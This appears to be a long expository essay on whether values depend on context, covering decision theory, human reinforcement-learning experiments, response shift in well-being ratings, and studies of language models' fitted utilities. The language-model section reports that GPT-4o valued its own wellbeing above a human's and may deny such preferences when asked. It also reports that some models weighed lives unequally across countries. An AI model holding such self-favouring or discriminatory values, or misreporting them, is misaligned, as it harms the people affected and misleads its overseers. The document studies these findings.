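If a dessert's value can depend on the menu it appears on, utilities can fit any pattern of choices. Three desserts make four menus with a real choice: three pairs and the full set. A person can pick one dessert from each menu in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. Without ties, there are only six ways to rank the desserts, so only six of the 24 patterns fit a ranking. But if we label every dessert with its menu, we can give whatever the person chose from that menu a utility of 1 and everything else on it 0. All 24 patterns then fit, but the utilities only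 record what she chose, and we can't use her choice from one menu to predict her choice from another.

In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, John Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, we can count taking the last apple as a different outcome from taking an apple when others remain, because taking the last one leaves the other guests without one, which is a good reason to prefer not to take it. We can't count having the pie as a different outcome when there is crème caramel in the kitchen, because that doesn't make the pie any worse.

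To apply the rule, though, we must already have judged that it matters whether other guests get an apple, and that it doesn't matter what else is in the kitchen. Someone who thinks table manners are silly could refuse to distinguish the two ways of taking an apple, and would then have to call the guest inconsistent. Broome's rule keeps the theory from being trivial, but it needs a value judgement as an input, so we can't derive all of a person's values from her choices alone.

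It is harder to agree about a famous pair of gambles from the French economist Maurice Allais. The prizes are in millions of francs:

| Gamble | 500 | 100 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| First choice, risky | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second choice, likelier win | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Second choice, larger prize | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe 100 million in the first choice and the gamble with the larger prize in the second. But nobody who chooses this way can be maximising expected utility, because the first choice implies that 0.11 u(100) is more than 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0), and the second implies that it is less.

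Suppose we distinguish plain "nothing" from "nothing, after turning down a guaranteed 100 million". If their utilities are 0 and −20, and the prizes have utilities of 10 and 12, the safe option is worth 10 and the risky one 1.2 + 8.9 − 0.2 = 9.9. In the second choice, the likelier, smaller prize is worth 1.1 and the larger one 1.2. Both of Allais's choices now maximise expected utility. But is it rational to mind more about getting nothing because one could have had a fortune? Some will say that regret is as real as any other pain, and others that the money is the same either way. We can't tell from Broome's rule which of them is right.

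Baccelli and Mongin ask whether redescribing the outcomes still works once we develop the new descriptions with the tools of decision theory. Using existing theories of regret and disappointment, they find that they can either keep the axiom that Allais attacked or reproduce his choices, but not both. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would rather keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and constrain the utility function.

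Such a constraint is easy to find for the dinner guest. Suppose an apple is always worth 2 to her, with 3 subtracted if it is the last one. If taking nothing is worth 0, we can use these two numbers to predict what she will do with a basket of any size. If she turned down an apple from a basket of five, we would know the model was wrong. The outcome still includes the context, but the only part of the context that matters is whether the apple is the last one.

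### A billion contexts

Real situations have many more features that could matter. The host may have insisted that the guest take the apple, or there may be a hungry child at the table. Suppose we list thirty such features, each of which is either present or absent. They can occur in

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

combinations. A guest who judged one of them every second, without sleeping, would need about 34 years to get through them all.

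Most philosophers on both sides accept that two situations can't differ morally without differing in some other way. This guarantees that some function maps complete descriptions of situations to moral verdicts. But the function might be just an enormous list, which neither side would call a principle. If the entries were unrelated, someone who knew all but one of them still couldn't infer the last.

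We can learn values only if they have some structure. If each feature always adds or subtracts the same amount, we need 31 numbers, one for each of the 30 features and one for the starting point. This assumption rules out both organic unities and holism. We could allow for some of them by adding a number for each pair of features, such as the −15 for pleasure combined with another's pain. There are 435 pairs, so we would need 466 numbers. Adding one for every set of three brings the total to 4,526, which is still manageable. If every possible combination could matter in its own way, we would again need more than a billion.

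The structure doesn't have to consist of sums. Schroeder reports that the philosopher Jeff Horty has built precise models that treat reasons as defaults. Other facts can defeat, strengthen or weaken these defaults according to general principles.

Dancy thinks that people can learn from experience without principles. An experienced judge knows the different ways cruelty can matter, just as a competent speaker knows many uses of "and" that have no single meaning in common. If something mattered in an earlier case, it may matter again, so the judge should check whether it does. McKeever and Ridge reply that someone can be reliable in new situations only if there are finitely many kinds of reason and they interact in regular ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the objections that people learn a great deal in other fields without principles, and that even a wise person's skill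 may fail in completely unfamiliar circumstances.

These objections seem fair, since it may be enough that similar situations usually have similar values. But that regularity is also a kind of structure, and it helps only someone who can tell which similarities matter. A basket of two apples looks more like a basket of one than a basket of twenty, yet it is rude to take the only apple and not rude to take one of two or one of twenty.

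### Could fixed values still go round in a circle?

The philosopher Larry Temkin holds that if the value of each thing depends only on its own features, "better than" must be transitive, so a ranking can never go round in a circle. He thinks transitivity can fail if the value also depends on what we compare the thing with. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, argues that values that stay fixed across contexts aren't enough to guarantee transitivity.

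Let V_B(A) be the value of A when we compare it with B. Values are fixed if V_B(A) = V_C(A), whatever B and C are. If each value is also a single number, and a higher number always means better, then "better than" is transitive, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. But a fixed value could also be a list of numbers, and then transitivity depends on how we compare the lists.

Muñoz's first example is majority rule, under which one thing is better than another if it is better for most people. Suppose we score three snacks by how good they are for Alan, Betty and Chico, in that order. Apples score (10, 0, 1), bananas (1, 3, 0) and cherries (0, 1, 2). Apples are then better than bananas, bananas better than cherries, and cherries better than apples, each for two of the three people. The ranking is circular even though each snack's scores stay the same in every comparison. Adding up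 the scores instead would put apples first, with 11.

Muñoz admits that majority rule is a poor way to combine values, because it ignores how much better one thing is than another. Even if Alan's 10 were ten million, cherries would still rank above apples. A more plausible case is Temkin's own decision about a fireplace. He could have none, a basic one for $800 or a better one for $1,100. The comfort of the basic fireplace seems worth $800, and the extra comfort of the better one seems worth another $300. But $1,100 seems too much to spend on sitting by a fire, so having no fireplace is better than having the $1,100 one.

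Temkin thinks that cases like this arise because what matters changes with the comparison. Muñoz gives each option a fixed cost and a fixed level of comfort, and explains the circle by a rule that the cheaper option is better when the costs are far apart and the more comfortable one is better otherwise. With "far apart" set at $1,000, the rule gives all three judgements. A sceptic can say that one of them must be wrong, since spending $800 and then another $300 means spending $1,100. That may be the right response to the fireplace case, but it needs an argument against the rule, and the fact that the costs and comforts are fixed isn't one.

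It can even be unclear whether context has changed a value or not. Suppose we may bring about one of three worlds, in which different people exist:

| World | Alan | Betty | Chico |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | does not exist | 5 |
| B | 5 | 20 | does not exist |
| C | does not exist | 5 | 20 |

Some people think that one world is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and that existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. Suppose there are three possible worlds, A, B and C. Only Alan exists in both A and B, and he is better off in A, so on this view A is better than B. Only Betty exists in both B and C, and she is better off in B, so B is better than C. Only Chico exists in both C and A, and he is better off in C, so C is better than A.

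Temkin thinks the value of A depends on what we compare it with, so Alan's 10 matters when we compare A with B but not when we compare A with C. Muñoz prefers to say that A always has the same three-part value, including the gap, and that when we compare two worlds we skip any person who is missing from one of them. He thinks a value should have one part for every real way in which a thing can be good, and B is good partly because Betty is happy in it, even if this doesn't count in its favour when we compare it with A. But both descriptions lead to the same verdicts about which things are at least as good as which, and Muñoz concedes that if a theory of value consists only of these verdicts, there is no difference between the two.

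## Do people and language models value things absolutely or relatively?

Anna may have lowered her rating of her lentil stew from 7 to 5 because she had started comparing it with her friend's cooking. Psychologists study such comparisons by letting people learn what something is worth in one setting and then offering it to them in another. People should still choose well if they have learned its absolute value, meaning its worth on a single scale that covers every setting. If they have learned only how it compares with the alternatives in the first setting, they should make predictable mistakes.

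"Absolute" has a narrower meaning here than in Wittgenstein's lecture. It describes how someone stores a payoff, not whether anything is good regardless of what people want.

### Learning in one pair, choosing in another

In 2021 Sophie Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Stefano Palminteri asked 800 people to choose between abstract symbols on a screen. Participants had to learn by trial and error how often each symbol won points. The eight symbols came in four fixed pairs. In two pairs the prize was 10 points, and in the other two it was 1 point. One symbol in each pair gave a prize 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. After 120 choices, participants chose between symbols they had never seen together.

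The most revealing new choice is between a 25 per cent chance of 10 points and a 75 per cent chance of 1 point. The first is worth more on average (2.5 points against 0.75), but it was the worse symbol in its original pair, while the second was the better symbol in its pair.

Standard models of trial-and-error learning, or reinforcement learning, assume that people keep an estimate Q of what each symbol is worth. When a symbol pays a reward R, the estimate moves part of the way towards it:

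new Q = Q + α(R − Q).

If α is 0.1 and Anna's estimate is 2, a payout of 10 raises it to 2.8. Over many rounds, her estimate settles near the average payoff. An absolute learner therefore ends up valuing the first symbol at about 2.5 and the second at about 0.75, and so chooses the first.

Under range normalisation, the learner first replaces each reward with its position between the worst and best outcomes in that setting:

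R′ = (R − min) / (max − min).

In a pair that pays 10 or nothing, 10 becomes 1. In a pair that pays 1 or nothing, 1 also becomes 1. The size of the prize disappears, and the learner remembers only how often each symbol won:

| Symbol | Average payoff | Average after range normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of 10 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 75% chance of 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
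| 25% chance of 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

This learner picks the 75 per cent chance of 1 point and gives up an average of 1.75 points each time. Her scores have the same flaw as Bentham's sums for Anna and her neighbour. Each pair of symbols has its own zero and unit, so the scores are comparable only within a pair.

Molinaro and Collins (2023) reanalysed the data in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*. They found that participants chose the better symbol in this test only 42 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Yet participants had learned something, because they had chosen correctly 69 per cent of the time while learning the original pairs.

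### A mixture of two values

An earlier, smaller experiment included losses. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, gave 60 people two pairs of symbols that could win them 1 euro or 10 cents, and two pairs that could lose them the same amounts. People then chose between every possible pairing of the symbols, without feedback. One symbol won 10 cents three times out of four, worth 7.5 cents on average, and another won 1 euro one time in four, worth 25 cents. People chose the first 71 per cent of the time when it was offered, and the second only 41 per cent.

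People also chose the better symbol from the 10-cent loss pair more often than the worse symbol from the 10-cent gain pair, by 56 per cent to 42, even though the loss symbol could never win them money and the gain symbol could never lose them any. Range normalisation can explain this. When the possible outcomes are −10 cents and 0, it rescales 0, the better outcome, to 1, so avoiding a loss counts as much as winning 10 cents does in the gain pair.

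But the participants weren't purely relative learners. They learned somewhat better when a euro was at stake than when 10 cents was, and that shouldn't happen if the size of the prize disappears. A mixture described their choices best:

R′ = ω × relative value + (1 − ω) × absolute value.

A small relative share can be enough to reverse a choice. Suppose we divide the points in the 2021 experiment by 10, so that both kinds of value run from 0 to 1. The 25 per cent chance of 10 points then averages 0.25 on either scale. The 75 per cent chance of 1 point averages 0.075 on the absolute scale and 0.75 on the relative one. The second symbol has the higher combined value once ω, the relative weight, is above 0.26, so someone who gives the absolute payoff almost three quarters of the weight can still choose wrongly. Bavard and colleagues found that the relative share grew as people learned and was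 associated with a better understanding of how the task was organised, so it isn't just a sign of confusion.

People differ in how much weight they give to absolute and relative value. Hayes and Touchard (2026), in *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data*, tracked the eyes of 50 people in a similar two-phase task and estimated each person's weights. In their formula, the "absolute" part is a reward's position in the range of everything seen in the experiment, and the relative part is its position among the outcomes of the current round. Both parts therefore depend on context, but the "absolute" part uses a wider one. Hayes and Touchard's model also predicted choices better when it included how long people looked at each symbol, so even a choice made without new information depends on more than learned value.

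### Eleven countries and two species

A 25 per cent chance of 10 points is riskier than a 75 per cent chance of 1, and participants may simply have disliked the risk. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* with 561 people in Argentina, Chile, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Morocco, Russia and the United States. Everyone did the learning experiment and then faced the same choices again with the odds and prizes written out.

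In the key test, people picked the better option 33 per cent of the time when they relied on what they had learned, and less than half the time in every country. They picked it about 60 per cent of the time when they could read the odds. Risk aversion can't explain the difference, because the gambles were the same. Choices between the other new pairs also fit range normalisation fairly well. For example, it predicts that people will choose a 75 per cent chance of 10 and a 75 per cent chance of 1 equally often, and they chose the larger prize only 56 per cent of the time.

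Attitudes to the written gambles varied between countries, but the researchers found no reliable differences in the key test after learning. In the preprint, they called relative valuation a "hardcoded feature of human cognition". In the published version, *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, Anllo, Bavard and colleagues (2024) say more cautiously that it is consistently present across countries. This caution is sensible because the study had about 51 people per country, most of them in their twenties, and could have missed moderate differences. Relative valuation could also be widespread without being innate.

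Evidence from rats makes it less likely that the effect comes from schooling or the wording of the instructions. Bordeaux Neurocampus' *Humans and Rats* describes a 2026 study in which people played for money and rats for food. Both learned a rich pair of options, A and B, and a poor pair, C and D. B gave a reward more often than C, but both species preferred C, which was the better option in its pair, while B was the worse option in its own. In the first of the three experiments, people chose B over C 28 per cent of the time and rats 30 per cent, though people chose B more often as the test went on.

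The range formula can't produce this result. Every option gives either a reward or no reward, so both pairs have the same range, and range normalisation would leave B ahead of C. The researchers' model instead subtracts the setting's average reward. Suppose A and B give a reward 90 and 60 per cent of the time, and C and D 40 and 10 per cent. The first pair averages 75 per cent and the second 25, so B scores −15 and C scores +15. An earlier version of the study, *Reference Point-Dependent Reinforcement Learning in Humans and Rats*, also reports that rewards have both an absolute and a relative effect on learning, and that the species differed in some details.

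### What do people compare an option with?

Subtracting an average and rescaling by a range are two ways of valuing things relatively. A third has long been the favourite among neuroscientists who study economic choice. Divisive normalisation, which they borrowed from research on perception, divides each reward by the sum of all the rewards in the setting:

R′ = R / (sum of the rewards).

With only two options, this often leads to the same choices as range normalisation. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, separated the two by adding a third option to some of the sets. The table shows what each formula predicts for an option that pays about 50 points:

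| Average payoffs in the set | Range normalisation | Divisive normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 50 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 14, 32, 50 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 14, 50, 86 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

In six experiments with 300 people, Bavard and Palminteri found that an option did not lose value when another one joined the set, although it should have if people divide each option's value by the sum of the values in the set. The best option in a set of three did at least as well in the later test as an equally good option from a pair. But people valued an option worth 50 much less if they had learned about it alongside one worth 86. They made the same errors when they rated each option's average payoff from 0 to 100, which suggests that the context had changed their beliefs about the options as well as their choices.

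Range normalisation didn't fit perfectly. Middle options should have scored halfway between the best and the worst, but people treated them as hardly better than the worst. To match the data, Bavard and Palminteri had to raise the normalised values to a power of about 3, which turns 0.5 into roughly 0.13.

Molinaro and Collins offer a simpler explanation. Perhaps people don't rescale rewards at all, but give themselves a bonus for reaching a goal, such as picking the best option available. The reward they learn from is then

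ω × goal reached (1 or 0) + (1 − ω) × actual reward.

Someone who orders chocolate ice cream and then notices the shop also has pistachio, which she likes better, still enjoys the chocolate but misses the bonus for getting the best option. A middle option never earns that bonus, so the goal model can explain its low score without an added exponent. In data from the first of Bavard and Palminteri's designs, the goal model matched people's behaviour better than range normalisation did. It did so again in a new preregistered experiment, which Molinaro and Collins then repeated with other participants.

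Two further experiments by Bavard and Palminteri, with 200 people, seem to support the same conclusion. In some rounds participants could see the best option but couldn't choose it, so they often took the middle one. They later valued these middle options much more highly. Bavard and Palminteri suggest that people pay more attention to outcomes they have obtained. But in those rounds the middle option was also the best they could get, so the goal model could explain the result too.

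Neither model describes everyone. Molinaro and Collins compared five models on the 2021 data, and their own fitted best for about 34 per cent of participants. Range normalisation and a simple habit of repeating whatever had just won each fitted best for 19 per cent, and purely absolute learning for only 8 per cent. So the evidence that most people's learned values depend on the alternatives is much stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

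### Is relative valuation a mistake?

Suppose a nerve cell can signal only ten levels. If it has to cover every price from 0 to 1,000 euros, each level spans 100 euros, and the cell can't distinguish a 2-euro coffee from a 5-euro one. If it adjusts to café prices between 0 and 10 euros, each level spans 1 euro. Neuroscientists call this efficient coding. The cell uses its few levels where the differences currently matter, but the same signal stands for different prices in a café and at a car dealer's.

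Brain cells do adjust in this way. Earlier work had found that neurons in a region behind monkeys' foreheads respond less to the same increase in value when the range on offer is wider. Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range*, found that this adjustment is incomplete. *Adaptive coding occurs in object categorization* found a similar effect in perception: people sorting pictures that blended a face with a house were more accurate on the same pictures when the series covered a narrower range of blends.

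LNC2, the Paris laboratory behind the 2021 experiment, argues that people decide better and faster when they treat each outcome as simply a win or a loss. It suggests that, because the brain doesn't know what task will come next, this gain makes up for the errors people make when an option appears in a new setting. Whether the gain is large enough must depend on how often options appear in new settings. Someone who always chooses between the same two canteens loses nothing by remembering only which is better. In the 2021 experiment, half of the choices were between symbols from different pairs, which is probably a larger share than in ordinary life. Molinaro and Collins found that the relative share was larger when participants saw what both symbols would have paid, and when they practised one pair at a time. These conditions make the original pairs easier to learn, so learning them well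 may lead to worse choices later.

The researchers can call that later choice an error because they fixed the standard in advance. Participants wanted points, and a point was worth the same whichever pair it came from. Most things people value don't come with such a standard. Bordeaux Neurocampus compares the effect to preferring the best dish in a mediocre meal to the worst dish in an outstanding one, even though the two dishes are equally good. This preference is a bias if we are judging only the cooking, but the first dish may have been worth more if we are judging what each added to the evening.

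These results also don't show that value itself is relative. Lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in ice, but the water still has a temperature, which we can measure with a thermometer. In the experiments, the average payoff serves as the thermometer because everyone accepts that more points are better. Anna has no such measure when she compares a career in law with one in music, so the results can give her reason to doubt her first impressions but don't show which career is better.

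### Language models at the slot machines

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, gave similar tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral in March and April 2024. These language models are now several generations old. The researchers adapted five tasks from experiments with people and described each option as a slot machine. The prompt for each new round contained the results of all the earlier ones, and the models' weights didn't change during a task.

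One version of the prompt just listed what each machine had paid, and the other also pointed out how the payouts in each round compared. These are the averages over 1,200 runs:

| | Payouts only | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, original sets | 74.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct choices, all combinations | 77.1% | 73.4% |
| Chose the machine with the better record in its own set | 69.8% | 82.9% |

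The comparisons helped the models with the original sets but hurt them in the later test, and people face the same trade-off. A machine with a better record in its own set is often the better machine overall, so Hayes and colleagues also calculated how often a perfect player would choose it. In one task, a perfect player would choose it 62.5 per cent of the time. The models chose it 72.1 per cent of the time when they saw only the payouts, and 92.6 per cent when they also saw comparisons. They exceeded the perfect player's rate in two of the five tasks without comparisons and in four with them.

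Efficient coding is a less obvious explanation for the models than for people, because the models had every payout in front of them as text and could have averaged the numbers, whereas people had to rely on memory. The models may have picked up the bias from human writing. Hayes and colleagues found preliminary signs of relative valuation inside a model trained only to predict text, so later training to follow instructions can't be the whole cause. Newer models may well do better on these tasks, and GPT-4 was already the most accurate of the four in the later test, at 84.7 per cent.

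### A utility for every outcome

Slot machine experiments test how a model values something it has just learned about, while other studies test what it already prefers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had 23 language models compare pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first. A model that always picked the first option would therefore count as indifferent between the two outcomes.

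They then fitted a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a spread of 1, the language model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. Adding 5 to every average would leave all these probabilities unchanged, and so would doubling every average and every spread. The choices therefore support an interval scale at most.

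More capable models fitted such a scale better. Their preferences were rarely circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and in the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent. Their utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense and don't merely repeat scattered opinions.

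Some of the fitted values are disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives, and looked for the numbers at which two curves reach the same utility. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives came out equal to one Japanese life. GPT-4o also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

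These rates depend on the shape of the curve. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. If two countries have the same coefficient a, a rate of ten to one means their curves are 2.3a apart, since ln 10 is about 2.3. Halving that gap would cut the rate to about 3.2 to one. A modest change in the fitted utilities can therefore greatly change how many lives seem to equal one.

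### The same choices in a school essay

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tests whether such utilities stay the same when the model's task changes. Five models (Qwen3, Mistral Small 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama) chose between every pair of 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven regions, sums of money, rescued animals and the shutdown of the AI itself. They chose either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They reasoned within the task before choosing, and each made 122,500 choices.

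The overall order hardly changed. On average, the rankings from two contexts had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means that they are identical. But the average outcome still moved by 2.5 places in a list of 50, and about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Correlations were lower within some groups of similar outcomes. For human lives they averaged 0.88, and for Qwen3 they fell to 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most.

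Exchange rates between outcomes varied more across the five contexts. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and calculated each rate by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. For money and human lives, it was 1.89 times the smallest.

The order of outcomes can stay the same while the rates between them change. If two outcomes have utilities of 4 and 2 in one context and 5 and 1 in another, the first ranks higher in both, but the ratio rises from 2 to 5. These ratios also depend on the choice of zero, as ratios of temperatures do. "No change" is a natural zero, but dividing by a utility close to zero magnifies small errors. That may be why the most extreme 5 per cent of pairs shifted by a factor of 38 or more on average. The median is less affected, though noise alone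 will make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest.

Random noise probably isn't the main cause of the changes. In a companion experiment, models ranked countries by qualities such as beauty and democracy. For one Llama model, changing the task made a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons. Rewording the prompt did so in 10 per cent, and changing the setting that controls randomness did so in 5 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues had checked whether translation, rewording or irrelevant text changed their utilities, but not whether a different task did. Leaving out the task didn't give a neutral average. In the utility experiment, the results without a stated task were further from the others than those of any context except Reddit.

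A defender of *Utility Engineering* could point out that the broad ranking survived, as we would expect if the models had values and expressed them somewhat differently in different settings. She could also say that a school essay isn't a sincere statement of its author's preferences, just as a speechwriter may choose arguments she would never use herself. Trhlik and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that they told the model what to write, not whom to imitate. But by their own account, a model writing the video script has to speak as the user who will present it, so the objection has some force there. They also accept that they can't tell a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user wants.

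For someone deploying the model, what it chooses may matter more than why. In six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so in two regions when writing the video script, and in none in the other three contexts. A safety test run in only one of these contexts could have missed this ranking.

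A model's values could be stable and still be wrong. If GPT-4o had equated ten American lives with one Japanese life in every context, that rate would have been stable but just as hard to defend. Some changes between contexts may also be appropriate, as when Sen's dinner guest takes an apple from a full basket but leaves the last one. To decide which changes are appropriate, or which of five exchange rates between lives and money a model should use, we need a view about what lives are worth, and we can't get one by collecting more of the model's choices.

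## Can a change in the person be told apart from a change in the scale?

When Anna's rating of her lentil stew fell from 7 to 5, she may have enjoyed it less, or she may have enjoyed it just as much but become a harsher judge. The same doubt arises whenever someone rates a thing twice, and it matters most when people rate their whole lives. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) points out that the British Treasury now encourages officials to assess policies by their effect on life satisfaction. If people change what they mean by a 7, a policy could improve their lives without changing their ratings.

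### One report, two unknowns

A rating depends on a hidden state, such as how satisfied someone is, and on a rule for turning that state into a number. Suppose Anna's satisfaction comes in units that nobody can observe, and she rates her life by this rule:

report = 10 × state / best life she can imagine.

At 30 her state is 70, the best life she can imagine is 100, and she reports a 7. At 40 she reports a 7 again. Here are three of the histories that would produce it:

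| | State | Best life imagined | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna at 30 | 70 | 100 | 7 |
| At 40, if her life has improved | 84 | 120 | 7 |
| At 40, if nothing has changed | 70 | 100 | 7 |
| At 40, if her life has got worse | 56 | 80 | 7 |

More surveys don't help, because each one gives us one more number but adds two more unknowns. After ten surveys, we have ten numbers and twenty unknowns. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could in principle determine it uniquely, and Anna's state isn't identifiable from her reports. A researcher who plots the reports and labels the line "happiness" has assumed that the best life Anna can imagine stayed the same.

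Prati and Senik use a slightly more general rule, in which both ends of the scale can move:

report = (state − k) / d.

Here k measures how far the bottom of the scale has shifted, and d measures how much the scale has stretched. If k rises from 0 to 2, a state that used to be rated 8 is rated 6. If d rises from 1 to 1.1 instead, the same state is rated 7.3.

### What might have changed

Suppose a railway opens behind Anna's neighbour's house. His rating of his life drops from 7 to 4, and a year later it is back at 7, although the trains still run. He may have adapted, so that he no longer wakes when a train passes and really is as satisfied as he used to be.

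Or he may be as miserable as ever but no longer think he could live in a quiet house, so he gives the same misery a higher number. This is rescaling, a change in what someone means by the points on a rating scale. Some researchers call it scale norming or recalibration. It resembles the range normalisation that occurs when people learn which rewards symbols bring, except that in rescaling only the report has to change.

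In a mixed case, he visits a cousin who lives under a flight path, starts comparing his house with hers, and feels better for it. His new reference point has changed how he feels as well as what he says. A council deciding whether to compensate him would want to know which story is true, because the second is the only one in which he still suffers as much as he did at first.

The economist Richard Easterlin made this problem famous by finding that a country's average reported life satisfaction barely rises over decades of economic growth, even though richer people report more satisfaction than poorer people at any given time. Easterlin argued that people's aspirations rise with their incomes, and that satisfaction depends on the gap between the two. Proponents of rescaling reply that people did become more satisfied, but also began to give the same level of satisfaction a lower rating. Both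 accounts predict flat average ratings, but in the first, aspirations affect satisfaction itself, while in the second, they affect only how people report it.

Even a good experiment can fail to tell a change in the person from a change in the scale. Prati and Senik describe a study by Stillman and colleagues of people who had entered a lottery to migrate to New Zealand. The winners earned much more than the losers and said that they had moved up since leaving home, but they didn't report higher well-being. Although the lottery made the two groups comparable, it couldn't ensure that they were still using the same scale.

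### Response shift

Health researchers call this family of problems "response shift". The term goes back to a puzzling result from 1979, which Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) describe in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*. Howard and colleagues studied a programme designed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the programme than they had before it, but said in interviews that it had helped. Howard suspected that the programme had changed what they counted as dogmatic. He proposed asking people at the end to rate again how they had been at the start, which is now known as the then-test.

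Researchers have since divided response shift into three kinds. Recalibration is a change in the respondent's internal standard. Someone rates his back pain 5 out of 10, then has a kidney stone, learns what a 10 can feel like, and now rates the same back pain 3. Reprioritisation is a change in how much the parts of a good life matter to the respondent. A driver disabled by a crash may come to care more about her friends and less about what her body can do. Reconceptualisation is a change in what the respondent takes a word to cover. After a depression, someone who used to think of exhaustion as purely physical may count it as part of mental health.

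Only recalibration is a fault in the measuring instrument. Suppose the driver rated her mobility 8 and her relationships 6 before the crash, and gave mobility 70 per cent of the weight. Now she rates them 4 and 9, and gives mobility 30 per cent.

| | Her life before | Her life after |
|---|---|---|
| By her old weights | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| By her new weights | 6.6 | 7.5 |

She reports 7.4 before the crash and 7.5 after it. Both reports are accurate, but her life has become much worse judged by her old weights and better judged by her new ones.

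Vanier and colleagues define response shift as the part of an observed change in scores that isn't explained by change in the thing the questionnaire is meant to measure. To apply this definition, we need to know how much that thing has changed, which is what we were using the questionnaire to find out.

### How large are the shifts?

*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies in which patients and others answered the same health questionnaires more than once. Response shift appeared in 130 of the studies (87 per cent). But the studies tested 4,868 separate effects, and only 793 of these (16 per cent) showed a shift.

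The second figure is more informative because the average study tested more than thirty effects. If the tests were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, thirty of them would produce at least one almost four times in five. The results also differed greatly by method. Shifts appeared in 39 per cent of the effects examined with then-tests, but in 8 per cent of those examined with models that test for changes in how a patient's answers relate to each other.

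Typical shifts were small. The median for recalibration was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, or 4 to 6 points on a questionnaire whose scores have a standard deviation of 20. For the other two kinds, the median rarely exceeded 0.15. Individual results ranged from zero to very large. The medians ignore direction, so even random noise would push them above zero. But if half the patients become stricter and half more lenient, the shifts cancel out in a group average and a study can miss them. Sawatzky and colleagues add that many of the benefits such questionnaires are used to detect are no larger than the typical shift, so a recalibration of 0.2 standard deviations could hide a real improvement of the same size.

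### Asking people how they answered

The most direct way to tell them apart is to ask people what they had in mind when they answered. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) brought together 14 studies that did this with patients, and all 14 inferred some response shift. After stem cell transplants, patients told Beeken and colleagues that their quality of life was "good for their age", or good considering what they had been through. Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues had cancer patients think aloud as they answered the same questions before and after radiotherapy. Before radiotherapy, most compared themselves with how they had been before the cancer. Afterwards, some compared themselves with other patients, or with their own first weeks of treatment. The standard of comparison changed in 152 of 342 pairs of answers.

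Interviews can also reveal changes that no one had thought to look for. Korfage and colleagues found that men treated for prostate cancer left their urinary and sexual problems out when they rated their health. The men spoke readily about these problems when asked, but didn't regard them as a matter of health.

This method assumes that people notice how they arrive at a number and can explain it, but often they can't. Many stroke patients in one of the studies said very little, or described the same problem in different words at different times. Some cancer patients couldn't define what they were rating. Ten of the 14 studies mentioned other possible explanations for their findings, such as poor memory or a wish to appear to be coping. The three kinds of shift also proved hard to separate, and reprioritisation and reconceptualisation often occurred together. This makes it difficult to correct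 for recalibration and leave the other two alone.

Prati and Senik asked 1,627 Americans directly whether their idea of the best possible life had changed over the past five years. Of these, 42 per cent said it had risen, 20 per cent said it had fallen and 38 per cent said it had stayed the same. This suggests that people notice rescaling, though the question used the example of someone whose ideal income had gone up, which may have led some people to answer "higher".

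### Grey circles

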